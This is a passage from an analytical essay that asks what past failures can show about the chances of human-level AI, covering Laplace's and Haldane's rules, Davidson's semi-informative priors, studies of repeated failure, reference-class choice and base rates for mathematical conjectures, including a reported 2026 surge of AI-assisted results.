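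Laplace's rule cannot help estimate whether success will ever come, because it treats eventual success as certain from the start. Under the rule, the chance of continued failure shrinks towards zero as the number of further attempts, m, grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. Haldane assigned half of the initial probability to the hypothesis that the pattern has no exceptions, which here means that success never comes. He spread the other half evenly over the possible chances of success.

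Under Haldane's version, the likelihood ratio in favour of "never" after n failures is n + 1. Seventy failures are certain if success is impossible and have an average probability of 1/71 if it is possible, so the probability of "never" rises from 50 percent to 71/72, or nearly 99 percent. The chance of success within ten years drops to about 0.2 percent.

Laplace's rule thus gives 12 percent and Haldane's 0.2 percent for the same record. Haldane's figure seems to favour the sceptic, but it depends on a strange assumption. An even spread over p implies that, if the goal is possible at all, success should probably have come in the first year or two, so seventy failures count heavily against its being possible. Hardly anyone who thought human-level AI possible in 1956 should have expected it by 1958.

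### What counts as one trial

Laplace's rule does not specify how long a trial should be, though a year is convenient. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the choice changes the estimate even when the history is the same, using the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without one is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or about 52 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the trials get shorter.

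They recommend dividing time infinitely finely, which gives

chance of no success in the next t years = 1 / (1 + t/T)

where T is the number of years without success so far. For AI, with T = 70 and t = 10, the chance of success is 12.5 percent, against 12.3 percent with yearly trials. After a long record, then, it hardly matters how finely we cut up time.

The estimate depends heavily on whether we count time or effort. We could reasonably count effort, since discoveries come from researchers' work. If we take Brooks's million person-years as the total so far, assume another million over the next ten years, and treat each person-year as a trial, the rule gives about a 50 percent chance of success in those ten years.

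We can also count effort in doublings. Going from one person-year to a million takes about 20 doublings, and adding another million is one more doubling.

| Trial unit | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A person-year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| A doubling of all person-years so far | 20 | 1 | 4.5% |

Measuring research effort in person-years assumes that the two-millionth person-year is as likely to produce the breakthrough as the first was. If effort is measured in doublings instead, the assumption is that ideas get harder to find, so researchers must keep doubling their total effort to have the same chance again. Choosing between these measures requires evidence about how research works, which the record of failure does not provide.

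If each person-year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule also estimates how much work remains after Brooks's million person-years without success. The chance of success before the total reaches 1.1 million is about 9 percent, and the chance that the job takes more than a hundred million in total is about 1 percent.

### Davidson's model

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much labour and computing power had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. He then estimated how likely that person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036.

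With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule would have given the founders of AI a 50 percent chance of success in their first year, when n is 0 and 1/(n + 2) is 1/2, and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. That early optimism still inflates the 20 percent figure. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he pointed out that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower completed in 2003, a 50 percent chance of collapsing in its first year.

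His repair is to replace the 2 in the formula with a larger number, N:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n)

The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success before anyone has failed. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The full model has another setting that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson found that reasonable values of this setting made little difference, and the formula here uses his preferred value. A "semi-informative prior" is a starting belief that includes some general knowledge, such as the fact that ambitious research usually takes a long time.

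He chose N by looking at several reference classes, which are groups of past cases to compare a new case with. One class was technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he lowered his estimate to a 25 percent chance within a century, which makes the first-trial probability about 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. He also reasoned that scientists in 2020 were working on perhaps ten technologies that could transform society, and that fewer than one of them would probably arrive every twenty years. That suggested an upper limit of about 1/100.

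He called all these arguments fairly weak. His preferred range ran from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

The table uses his formula to compare the chance of success in a 16-year period before any failures with the chance after 64 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, no failures yet | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
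| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failures lower the estimate much more in the top row than in the bottom row, where they barely change it. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries would not be surprised by the failures since then. Davidson concluded that the record can rule out great confidence in very short timelines but can't justify a very low probability of near-term AGI. Anyone who holds such a low probability must have started with most of that pessimism.

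Bouchard puts the chance of success by 2032 at well under 0.1 percent. To get even as low as 0.1 percent from the record of failure alone, this model requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000, which amounts to thinking in 1956 that the work would probably take around seven thousand years. Nearly all the support for Bouchard's figure would therefore have to come from Bouchard's other arguments.

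The model also makes Haldane's result less extreme. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy failures have an 81 percent chance of happening even if AGI is possible, so they raise the probability that it is impossible from 50 percent to only 55 percent, compared with the 99 percent in Haldane's result. When Davidson tried an initial probability of 20 percent that AGI is impossible, 64 failures raised it to 23 percent.

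### The effect of researchers and computing power

Davidson got a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036 using his central inputs and counting each year as a trial. In the labour version, he instead counted each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. He set the chance per trial so that the two versions would match if AI research had grown at 4.3 percent a year, the long-run growth rate of American research. But the number of AI papers had been growing at about 11 percent a year. Faster growth meant more trials per year, which raised the central estimate to 8 percent.

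In the computing version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computing had become about a hundred billion times cheaper since 1956, and companies were also spending more on it. The central estimate of the chance of success was 15 percent. It depended partly on how much the most expensive training run would cost by 2036. The cautious assumption was $100 million and the aggressive one was $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million, which put the field past the cautious figure thirteen years early. More trials have therefore already happened and failed than the cautious forecast allowed for, and more probably lie ahead.

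Davidson combined the three versions, gave 10 percent of the initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had expected success before 2020. His overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (with a range from 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

He also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the central estimate would fall to 4.6 percent. Most of that fall comes from having only 11 of the original 16 years left, rather than from the five extra failures.

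### Objections to the model

Critics have asked whether research consists of trials at all. Nobody, for example, tried to build AGI in 1956 and concluded at the end of the year that the attempt had failed. A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the model, argued that a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense as a distinct event and that giving it a probability is useless.

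Davidson had a fairly good answer, which is to drop the talk of trials and treat the model as a spread of guesses about how many years, researchers or computations AGI will need in total. The arithmetic is the same. But somebody still has to choose the guesses, and moving the first-trial probability across his preferred range changes the yearly version's estimate from 1.5 percent to 9 percent.

The model also gives every trial the same chance of success, which is wrong if AGI needs several discoveries in a row. A team that needed ten breakthroughs had no chance in 1957 but might have a decent one after making nine. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must meet several separate requirements. He kept the total chance of success over the first hundred years fixed, so these versions moved probability from earlier years to later ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, two requirements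 raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and a hundred raised it to 6.9 percent.

Extra requirements make success by 2036 more likely, which seems odd. This happens because the person in isolation knows only that something is unfinished, and it might be just one last step. Someone who knew that eight of ten steps remained would give a much lower figure, but would have to know something about the state of AI research.

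A sceptic could also count failures from an earlier date, since people were trying to save labour long before 1956. When Davidson started from 5000 BC and counted every year equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to about 0.2 percent. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When he instead weighted each year in proportion to its technological progress or population, the seven thousand years amounted to a few hundred trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate was then about 3 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the 1956 start.

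The method is also not obviously too generous to hopeless projects. For alchemy, one would count from a much earlier starting date, give more initial weight to impossibility and take into account that almost nobody is working on it. The estimate would then be close to zero, as it should be. This defence works, but it also shows how much the result depends on who chooses the inputs.

A single figure of 8 percent does not show how little evidence supports it. We might give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a coin we have tossed ten thousand times and to one we have never seen, but we should be much readier to change our estimate for the second. Davidson gave a wide range and called his inputs highly subjective. He had not tested his method on old forecasts, and suggested that someone collect the technologies people expected in 1920 and check how well the method would have done.

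Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, value the model more as a check on other forecasts than for its numbers. That seems right, although they also summarise it as pointing to the middle of this century, which is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent chance by 2100. They complain that AGI forecasters have almost no predictions with known outcomes by which to judge their accuracy, and that outsiders have rarely tested the influential models.

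### What the formulas leave out

Every formula in this section counts an attempt that fell just short the same as one that came nowhere close. Yet how an attempt failed is often the best evidence available. If we count from Cayley's design of 1799, Laplace's rule would have given powered flight about a 1 percent chance in 1903. Someone who had watched the Wrights' glider in the autumn of 1902 should have given a much higher figure.

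Unlike the rule of succession, Bayes' rule can easily take in such evidence. In the earlier example, the estimated chance that the goal was reachable stood at 25 percent after five independent failures. Suppose a sixth team builds a prototype that does half the job, and that such a prototype is six times as likely if the goal is reachable as if it is not. The odds rise from about 1 to 3 to about 2 to 1, or 66 percent, so this one result more than offsets the five failures. Conversely, if each new project stalls at exactly the same point as the last, the estimate should fall further than the number of failures alone would suggest.

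Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what researchers in the field believed, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He thought this made his figures for the first few years too high, since the systems of 2020 were clearly a long way from AGI. But anyone who relied on his model alone would also have learned nothing from the language models that appeared afterwards.

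The formulas also assume that conditions stay the same. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the earlier failures happened under harder conditions, and it is a mistake to average them with future trials. Davidson allowed for this by counting trials only from 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computing power as a human brain may use. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/100, that raises the estimate for 2036 from 8.9 to 12 percent. With 1/300, the estimate rises by less than one percentage point, because the earlier failures had barely lowered it.

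Conditions can also get worse. A war, a ban or a loss of funding would mean fewer trials in the next ten years, whatever unit is used to count them. Anyone who restarts the count after each disappointment, believing the tools are better this time, will never accumulate a record of failures that could lower their estimate.

These formulas can only lower the estimated chance per trial as time passes, because the count of failures can only grow. Between 2022 and 2023, the count for AI rose by one failed year. Sarma and colleagues report that over the same period, the median date by which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Small changes in wording can move such answers by ten years or more, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But the researchers had just seen ChatGPT and were right to treat it as evidence.

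## What do complete records show that hand-picked examples hide?

A count of failures means little unless the rule for which cases to include was set before the outcomes were known. Failure lists and persistence cases rarely meet that condition. A few records come much closer, including thirty years of applications for an American research grant and several published lists of unsolved mathematical problems. Among the grant applicants, the number of past failures barely predicted who would eventually succeed. On the mathematical problems, progress had been slow for decades but sped up sharply within a few months of 2026.

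### Columbus and Bozo the Clown

Almost any technology that took more than one try to succeed has a list of earlier failures. The transatlantic telegraph cable broke repeatedly in 1857 and 1858. One cable carried messages for about three weeks in 1858 before it failed, and another snapped in mid-ocean in 1865. A sceptic could have cited those failures as discouraging evidence that year, but a ship laid a lasting cable in 1866. A similar list for video calling would start with the Picturephone, which AT&T launched in 1970 and soon gave up for lack of customers.

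The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar point about misunderstood geniuses in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. People laughed at Columbus, the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, he wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Persistence, like ridicule, is found among people who fail as well as those who succeed. James Paige spent about two decades perfecting a typesetting machine, and Mark Twain invested a fortune in it, but it was too delicate for daily use and a rival machine took the market. People rarely mention Paige, or Edison's iron mine, when they encourage an inventor.

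Anyone who succeeds after many failures must have persisted, so we can't learn from success stories alone how often persistence works. We could find a hundred such stories whether it works half the time or once in ten thousand times. To find out how often it works, we have to follow everyone who failed and kept trying.

### People who fail and try again

In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied records of success and failure in three very different fields. The first dataset held all 776,721 applications that 139,091 scientists made between 1985 and 2015 for an R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health. The second covered 58,111 start-ups with venture capital, and the third covered 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations. They counted a start-up as successful if it went public or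 sold for a high price within five years of its first investment, and an attack as successful if it killed someone.

People counted as unsuccessful if at least five years had passed since their last failure without another try. This group was about as large as the group that eventually succeeded. The two groups had also failed about equally often, and a statistical test found no significant difference between their runs of failures in any of the three fields. If we know only that someone has failed six times, we know very little about which group they belong to.

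The groups differed in how their attempts changed. The gaps between failures kept getting shorter for people who eventually succeeded but not for the others, and the difference was already visible by the second gap. Both groups started at the same level, as measured by reviewers' scores, investment or number of people wounded, but only those who eventually succeeded improved between their first and second attempts. For the grants, that improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Given a random pair of scientists, one who eventually succeeded and one who didn't, Yin and colleagues could identify the one who succeeded about 70 percent of the time using only the timing of their first three failures. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

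They explain this with a simple model of how people reuse their work. A grant application has many parts, such as a budget, a data plan and early results. For each part, the applicant either writes a new version, whose quality is a matter of luck, or reuses the best version from the last few attempts. The better the old version, the less likely the applicant is to replace it. The model's main setting, *k*, is the number of earlier attempts the applicant looks back at.

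A slightly longer memory can make a large difference, because there is a threshold. In one of the simulations, applicants who looked back at only one attempt stopped improving, while those who looked back at two kept getting better and faster. An applicant with too short a memory loses a good budget after an unlucky rewrite or two and has to find it again. Applicants below the threshold do as much work as the others or more, but they spend more of it rewriting, including parts that were already fine.

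This pattern fits the Wrights, who kept their working control system and changed the faulty wing. But it has two limits as evidence about AI. Every round of R01 applications has some winners, so the goal is certainly reachable, but nobody can be sure that human-level AI is. Also, some people in the unsuccessful group might have won on their next try. Good reviews could also explain part of the pattern, since applicants who nearly won have a reason to reapply quickly, although the results held when Yin and colleagues left out revised applications.

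Start-ups allow a more direct comparison, between people who have failed and people who have never tried. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2009), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, compared founders with different histories, using several thousand venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2003, according to strategy+business' *Success Breeds Success in Startups*. One of the study's co-authors, Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, gave the chances that a founder's next company would go public:

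| Founder's history | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30% |
| Failed before | 20% |
| First company | 18% |

Founders who have failed are thus about as likely to succeed as first-time founders. This is evidence against the idea that founders learn a lot from failure, and also against the idea that one failure predicts another. Even the two-point advantage may not come from learning, because investors had to choose these founders a second time and presumably turned away the worst of them.

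Success is much more informative than failure here because it is rarer. Suppose about a quarter of founders are skilled and succeed 40 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 percent of the time. Beginners then succeed about 18 percent of the time overall. If founders learn nothing from their first attempt, those who succeeded have a 28 percent chance the next time, and those who failed have a 16 percent chance. Most founders of both kinds fail at first, so one failure is weak evidence of which kind a founder is. Most ambitious research projects fail too, so one more failed project on a sceptic's list likewise adds little evidence.

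People who hear about a failure overestimate how likely success is to follow. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) describes 11 studies, which had more than 1,800 participants in all according to the news report *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024). In the first study, 300 people estimated how many candidates pass a professional exam after failing it once. They guessed that 58 percent of law graduates pass the bar exam on the second try. The true figure is 35 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn’t Romanticize Failure* (2024).

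That result might only show that people overrate law graduates. Another study ruled this out. Its participants learned that a trainee teacher had scored 219 out of 300 on a licensing exam, and some also learned that this was a failing score. Only those who knew about the failure overestimated how much the trainee would improve. In a third study, oncology nurses got a question wrong, learned of their mistake, and later answered the same question again. Other nurses predicted that 86 percent would get it right the second time. About half did, which is what guessing would produce on a question with two possible answers.

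Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues think people overestimate the benefits of failure partly because they assume those who fail examine what went wrong. Many don't, because it is unpleasant. When the researchers told participants how few heart-attack survivors actively think about their health, the participants made more realistic forecasts.

Failure does seem to help some people. Kellogg Insight also mentions a study by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, who compared young scientists who narrowly missed a grant with others who narrowly won one. Among those who stayed in research, the near-missers went on to do better, and the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the near-missers who had left. None of this evidence is about technologies, but it bears on how an audience reacts to examples. Somebody who hears the story of Edison's lamp in reply to a list of failures will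 probably give it more weight than it deserves.

### Laudan's list of false theories

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar list for more than forty years. Scientific realists hold that when a theory predicts well, we have good reason to think it is at least roughly true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan answered them with about a dozen false theories that had worked well in their day. They included the theories that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid, and that light travels through an invisible ether. Laudan wrote that he could extend the list "ad nauseam", and guessed that for every successful old theory we still accept, there are half a dozen we have given up.

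Like Laudan, the sceptic who argues from past failures tries to discredit an encouraging sign by listing cases in which it misled people. Laudan listed theories that were successful but false, and the sceptic lists projects that had impressive demonstrations and confident experts but did not produce human-level AI.

Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that a list of successful but false theories, like Laudan's, can be long even when success is a very reliable sign of truth. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true, and that 95 percent of the true theories predict well but only 5 percent of the false ones do. Then 19 true theories succeed, and so do 49 false ones. Laudan could list all 49, but success would still be strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a theory is true from 2 percent to 28 percent. To judge how reliable success is, we would also have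 to count the 931 false theories that did not predict well, which historians seldom study.

This reply also applies to AI, but it helps the enthusiast less than it helps the realist. A promising demonstration may be a good sign even if a sceptic can list many that led nowhere. At 28 percent, though, it would still probably lead nowhere. The realist can add that scientists propose better theories today than they did in 1700, so the starting figure is now higher than 2 percent. An enthusiast needs a comparable reason to think the starting odds for AI have improved.

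A second group of critics attacked Laudan's sampling. In a 2013 article, Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a reference work and judged that nearly three-quarters were still accepted and that scientists had abandoned only about 15 percent. Laudan's defenders can answer that people once accepted phlogiston too, so acceptance today doesn't prove truth. An AI sceptic can't give that answer, because anyone can check whether a translation program translates. Random sampling would therefore work better for projects than it does for theories. For example, a researcher could record what became of every computing project that one agency funded in 1985. The choice of agency and year would still affect the result, but much less than picking five famous disasters would.

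Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's examples were also too old to be representative. The volume of research had been doubling every fifteen to twenty years, so scientists had done most of their work since about 1950, while most of the examples were from much earlier. Fahrbach wrote that few of the best theories had been rejected in those recent decades. K. Brad Wray objected that scientists in earlier periods could have said the same about their own recent past.

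AI research has grown even faster. At the 11 percent a year that Davidson reported for AI papers, the latest ten years always contain about 65 percent of all papers. The famous failures of the 1960s and 1980s therefore come from a small early share of the work, but a promoter of expert systems in 1985 could have quoted the same 65 percent. Fahrbach's argument also works only if the results of the recent work are known. The theories he discusses have been tested for decades, while many of the largest AI projects are still going on, so it is too early to count them as successes or failures.

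Realists have also shortened Laudan's list. Stathis Psillos and others removed theories that had never made a risky new prediction, which left caloric, the ether and few others. We can shorten a list of technology failures in the same way. For example, we could exclude the Fifth Generation project as a test of common sense, since nobody there was working on common sense. This is fair only if we apply the same test to the successes. Excluding every failure as "not a real attempt" would leave a perfect but uninformative record.

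### Choosing what to compare AI with

Even a random sample has to be drawn from some class of cases, and someone has to choose that class. John Venn, who devised the Venn diagram, noted in 1866 that any single event belongs to an unlimited number of classes. A fifty-year-old man with a bad lung belongs to the class of fifty-year-olds and the class of lung patients, which have different death rates. The base rate, or share of cases that succeeded, therefore depends on which class is chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

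AI plausibly belongs to at least four classes. As a large, expensive undertaking, it resembles railways and dams. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that very few of more than 16,000 big projects kept to their budgets and schedules. AI is also software, and the Standish Group surveyed American companies about their software projects in 1994. Start-ups are a third class, and open scientific questions are a fourth. The table's figures for open questions come from mathematical conjectures.

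| Class | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Big projects | On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| Big projects | On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |
| Software projects, 1994 | On budget, on time and with every planned feature | 16% |
| Software projects, 1994 | Finished at all | 69% |
| First-time founders with venture capital | Company goes public | 18% |
| Famous conjectures | Settled within 10 years | 6% |
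| Famous conjectures | Settled within 70 years | 34% |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, and much of that spread comes from how success is defined rather than from the class. The success rate for software projects rises from 16 to 69 percent when late projects are no longer counted as failures. A project that produced human-level AI two years late and at double its budget would fail by the stricter standard, but anyone waiting for human-level AI would consider it a great success. Critics of the Standish survey similarly complain that it measures how good companies are at estimating costs as much as how good they are at software.

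The top five rows also count projects, whereas near-term AI is a goal that many projects share. The French company digging the Panama Canal collapsed in 1889, and the Americans opened the canal in 1914. A list of failed projects would include the French attempt, even though the goal was eventually reached. If twenty teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. If they all succeed or all fail together, it is 10 percent. Most real fields are somewhere in between, so a base rate for projects is consistent with a wide range of chances of reaching the goal.

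The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class for AI is earlier attempts at human-level AI. All of them failed, but they were too few and too similar in method to provide reliable statistics. Railways provide good data on thousands of cases, but they are hardly relevant to AI because people already knew how to build them.

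Open conjectures are probably the best match for AI of the four. Nobody knows in advance how to settle one, many people try, and the question remains open after each of them gives up. They differ from AI in that a proof needs no factory or data centre, and some conjectures may have no proof. Their great practical advantage is that mathematicians write their open problems down.

### How long conjectures stay open

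*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's page for the research group AI Impacts, gives a base rate of this kind. The group collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and settled, and updated the list in 2020.

Unsolved problems are hard to include because nobody knows how long they will stay open, but leaving them out would make mathematicians look much faster than they are. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research that counts each problem for as long as it has been observed. Suppose mathematicians settle one of ten conjectures in its first 20 years, so that 90 percent remain open. Three of the remaining nine are too recent to follow any further. If mathematicians settle one of the other six in its next 20 years, the estimated share still open drops by a sixth, from 90 to 75 percent.

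The results fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and so on. In any one year, an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved, the same figure that Davidson used. On this curve, the chance doesn't depend on age, so a problem that has been open for 160 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week.

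Bergal lists several biases that could distort the figure. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it, which would make progress look too fast, or if it was hard, which would make progress look too slow. These biases may or may not cancel out.

Lists of problems that mathematicians wrote down beforehand avoid some of this. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, collected several in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) to find out whether AI had changed the rate of discovery. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of about 100 problems since 2018, and mathematicians settled 13 of them between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, half the list would be settled in about 35 years, more than three times as fast as the famous conjectures. Green presumably chose problems he thought people could make progress on.

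The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, shows a different pattern. Researchers have settled 17 of them, 13 by 2010 and only four since. We would expect this if the easier problems are settled first, and it means that the smooth curve, on which a problem's age makes no difference, can't be quite right. The base rate for the whole list is probably too high for a problem that has already resisted many attempts to settle it, and a sceptic can fairly say the same about human-level AI.

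Dates can be misleading even on a complete list. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) counted 111 that changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of these changed because someone found a solution that was already years old. METR tried to date the solutions properly and found a rise in 2024 that it could not explain.

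### Thirty-two problems in six months

In August 2026 METR found three problems on its older lists that people had solved with the help of AI that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. By December the acceleration was obvious without a statistical test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI systems or by people working with them. That was more than had been solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record was four in a year.

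Mathematicians had been settling roughly one problem every six months on Green's list of about 100. At the slower rate of the 117-year curve for famous conjectures, about one of 100 open problems would be settled every twenty months, or 0.3 in six months. If the problems are settled independently, the chance of settling 32 in six months at that rate is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. The probability is so low because the curve is based on a constant rate, and the rate had changed. On 19 November, the chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, within a year was 0.6 percent according to the curve. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it the next day, working with the company's unreleased Claude models.

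The 32 solutions were not independent, because most of them resulted from the arrival of AI systems that were good enough at mathematics. Like the failures of teams that share a flaw, they count for little more than a single event. The earlier decades of slow progress were not independent evidence either, since mathematicians worked on every problem without such systems. Even a record with many cases is weak evidence about what happens under different conditions.

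djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. AI therefore doesn't seem to have succeeded only on false conjectures, where a computer can search for the one counterexample needed.

In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's record in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *About FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the early results an "existence proof", which shows that AI can do important mathematics but not how often. Epoch AI built a fixed list of problems to find out how often it can.

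The number of failures is known for one large batch of problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000, so the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it was given. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. An earlier announcement had put the success rate at 45 percent.

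The failure rate of more than 90 percent, which would look terrible on a sceptic's list, hardly matters here because each result took the equivalent of about three hours of a commercial chatbot's computing time. Leech and colleagues price that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At the top of that range, 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million if the failed ones cost as much as the successful ones. Edison's attempts were also cheap enough for him to fail often, but Langley's were not.

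The new rate is no safer to extrapolate than the old one. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, predicted that 99 percent of current questions would be solved by the end of the year. Solving thirty-two of the top hundred is remarkable, but it is far short of 99 percent. If the easier problems are solved first, as they were in computational geometry, the rate should fall unless AI systems improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

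Mathematics is also a hand-picked example in one respect, because people now cite it for what happened there. In the same report, METR found that discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. People reported 36 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in the first half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in the search for more efficient algorithms. The chess program Stockfish was improving at about its usual pace, and Gurobi, a program that companies use for scheduling and logistics, seemed to be improving more slowly than before. Someone who had looked only at security or only at chess would have reached a confident but one-sided conclusion.

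One entry in that third group was out of date within three months. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work needed to multiply two tables of numbers grows as the tables get bigger. METR noted in August that six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713, and saw no sign of acceleration. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). That reduction was about fifty times as large as the previous six combined.

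A forecaster can allow for such jumps without predicting any particular one. The 117-year curve gives a famous conjecture about a 6 percent chance of falling within ten years. Suppose that each year there is also a 2 percent chance that someone finds a powerful new method, and that if this happens, half of the open conjectures fall by the end of the decade. The chance that the method arrives within ten years is 18 percent, and the overall chance for a given conjecture rises to

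0.82 × 6% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 14%

About two-thirds of this comes from a method that is not in the record. The 2 percent is invented, and no count of old conjectures could have produced it. A forecaster who wanted a better number in 2020 would have had to stop counting theorems and look at what was holding mathematicians back and whether anything was about to change that.

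## How can one tell a hard problem from an attempt made too early?

The best test is to name what a failed attempt lacked, wait until it exists, and see whether the old method works. This can take decades, and few people name the missing thing in advance. In the meantime, people rely on quicker signs, such as a proof that the goal is impossible, an obstacle that stops every approach, or steady progress on some measurement. All of these signs can mislead. The best-documented example is neural networks, which most researchers gave up on twice.

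### Proofs of impossibility

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle. It was right about all four. Physicists established in the 1840s that energy is conserved, which rules out perpetual motion, and proofs in 1837 and 1882 showed that the three geometry problems cannot be solved with ruler and compass. In 1775 the Academy already had good arguments from mechanics against perpetual motion, but in geometry it relied largely on the many failed solutions its members had read. Its decision on geometry is therefore a very good example of an argument from past failures reaching the right conclusion.

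A proof that something is impossible is much stronger evidence than a record of failed attempts, but it holds only under its own assumptions. No method can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but a method that historians usually credit to Archimedes works if the ruler has two marks on it.

No known proof rules out human-level AI. People do intellectual work with their brains, which are physical objects, so physics permits it. A sceptic can reply that brains may use some process that computers can't imitate, but nobody has identified one. But we can't infer from the existence of brains how long it takes to build something equivalent.

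### An obstacle that stops every approach

When unrelated methods fail at the same point, the problem itself is probably hard. Alchemists heated, dissolved and distilled metals for many centuries without making gold. Every chemical method failed for the same reason: a chemical reaction supplies a few electronvolts of energy per atom, and changing one element into another takes millions. Physicists turned bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator in 1980, but the process cost far more than the gold was worth.

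The need for everyday knowledge seemed to be an obstacle like this for AI in the 1980s. Translation programs, expert systems and robots all lacked such knowledge, which is needed, for example, to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. Kassan concluded that no program could make sense of ordinary sentences without extensive knowledge of the world.

He was right that programs need the knowledge. But most of the approaches that had failed shared a crucial step, which was having people write that knowledge down. Language models learn it from text instead.

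### Fusion and measured progress

A fusion reactor heats hydrogen until the nuclei merge and release energy. In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a reactor to produce more energy than it uses. Researchers multiply these three quantities to track progress. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s the product rose about ten-thousandfold. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

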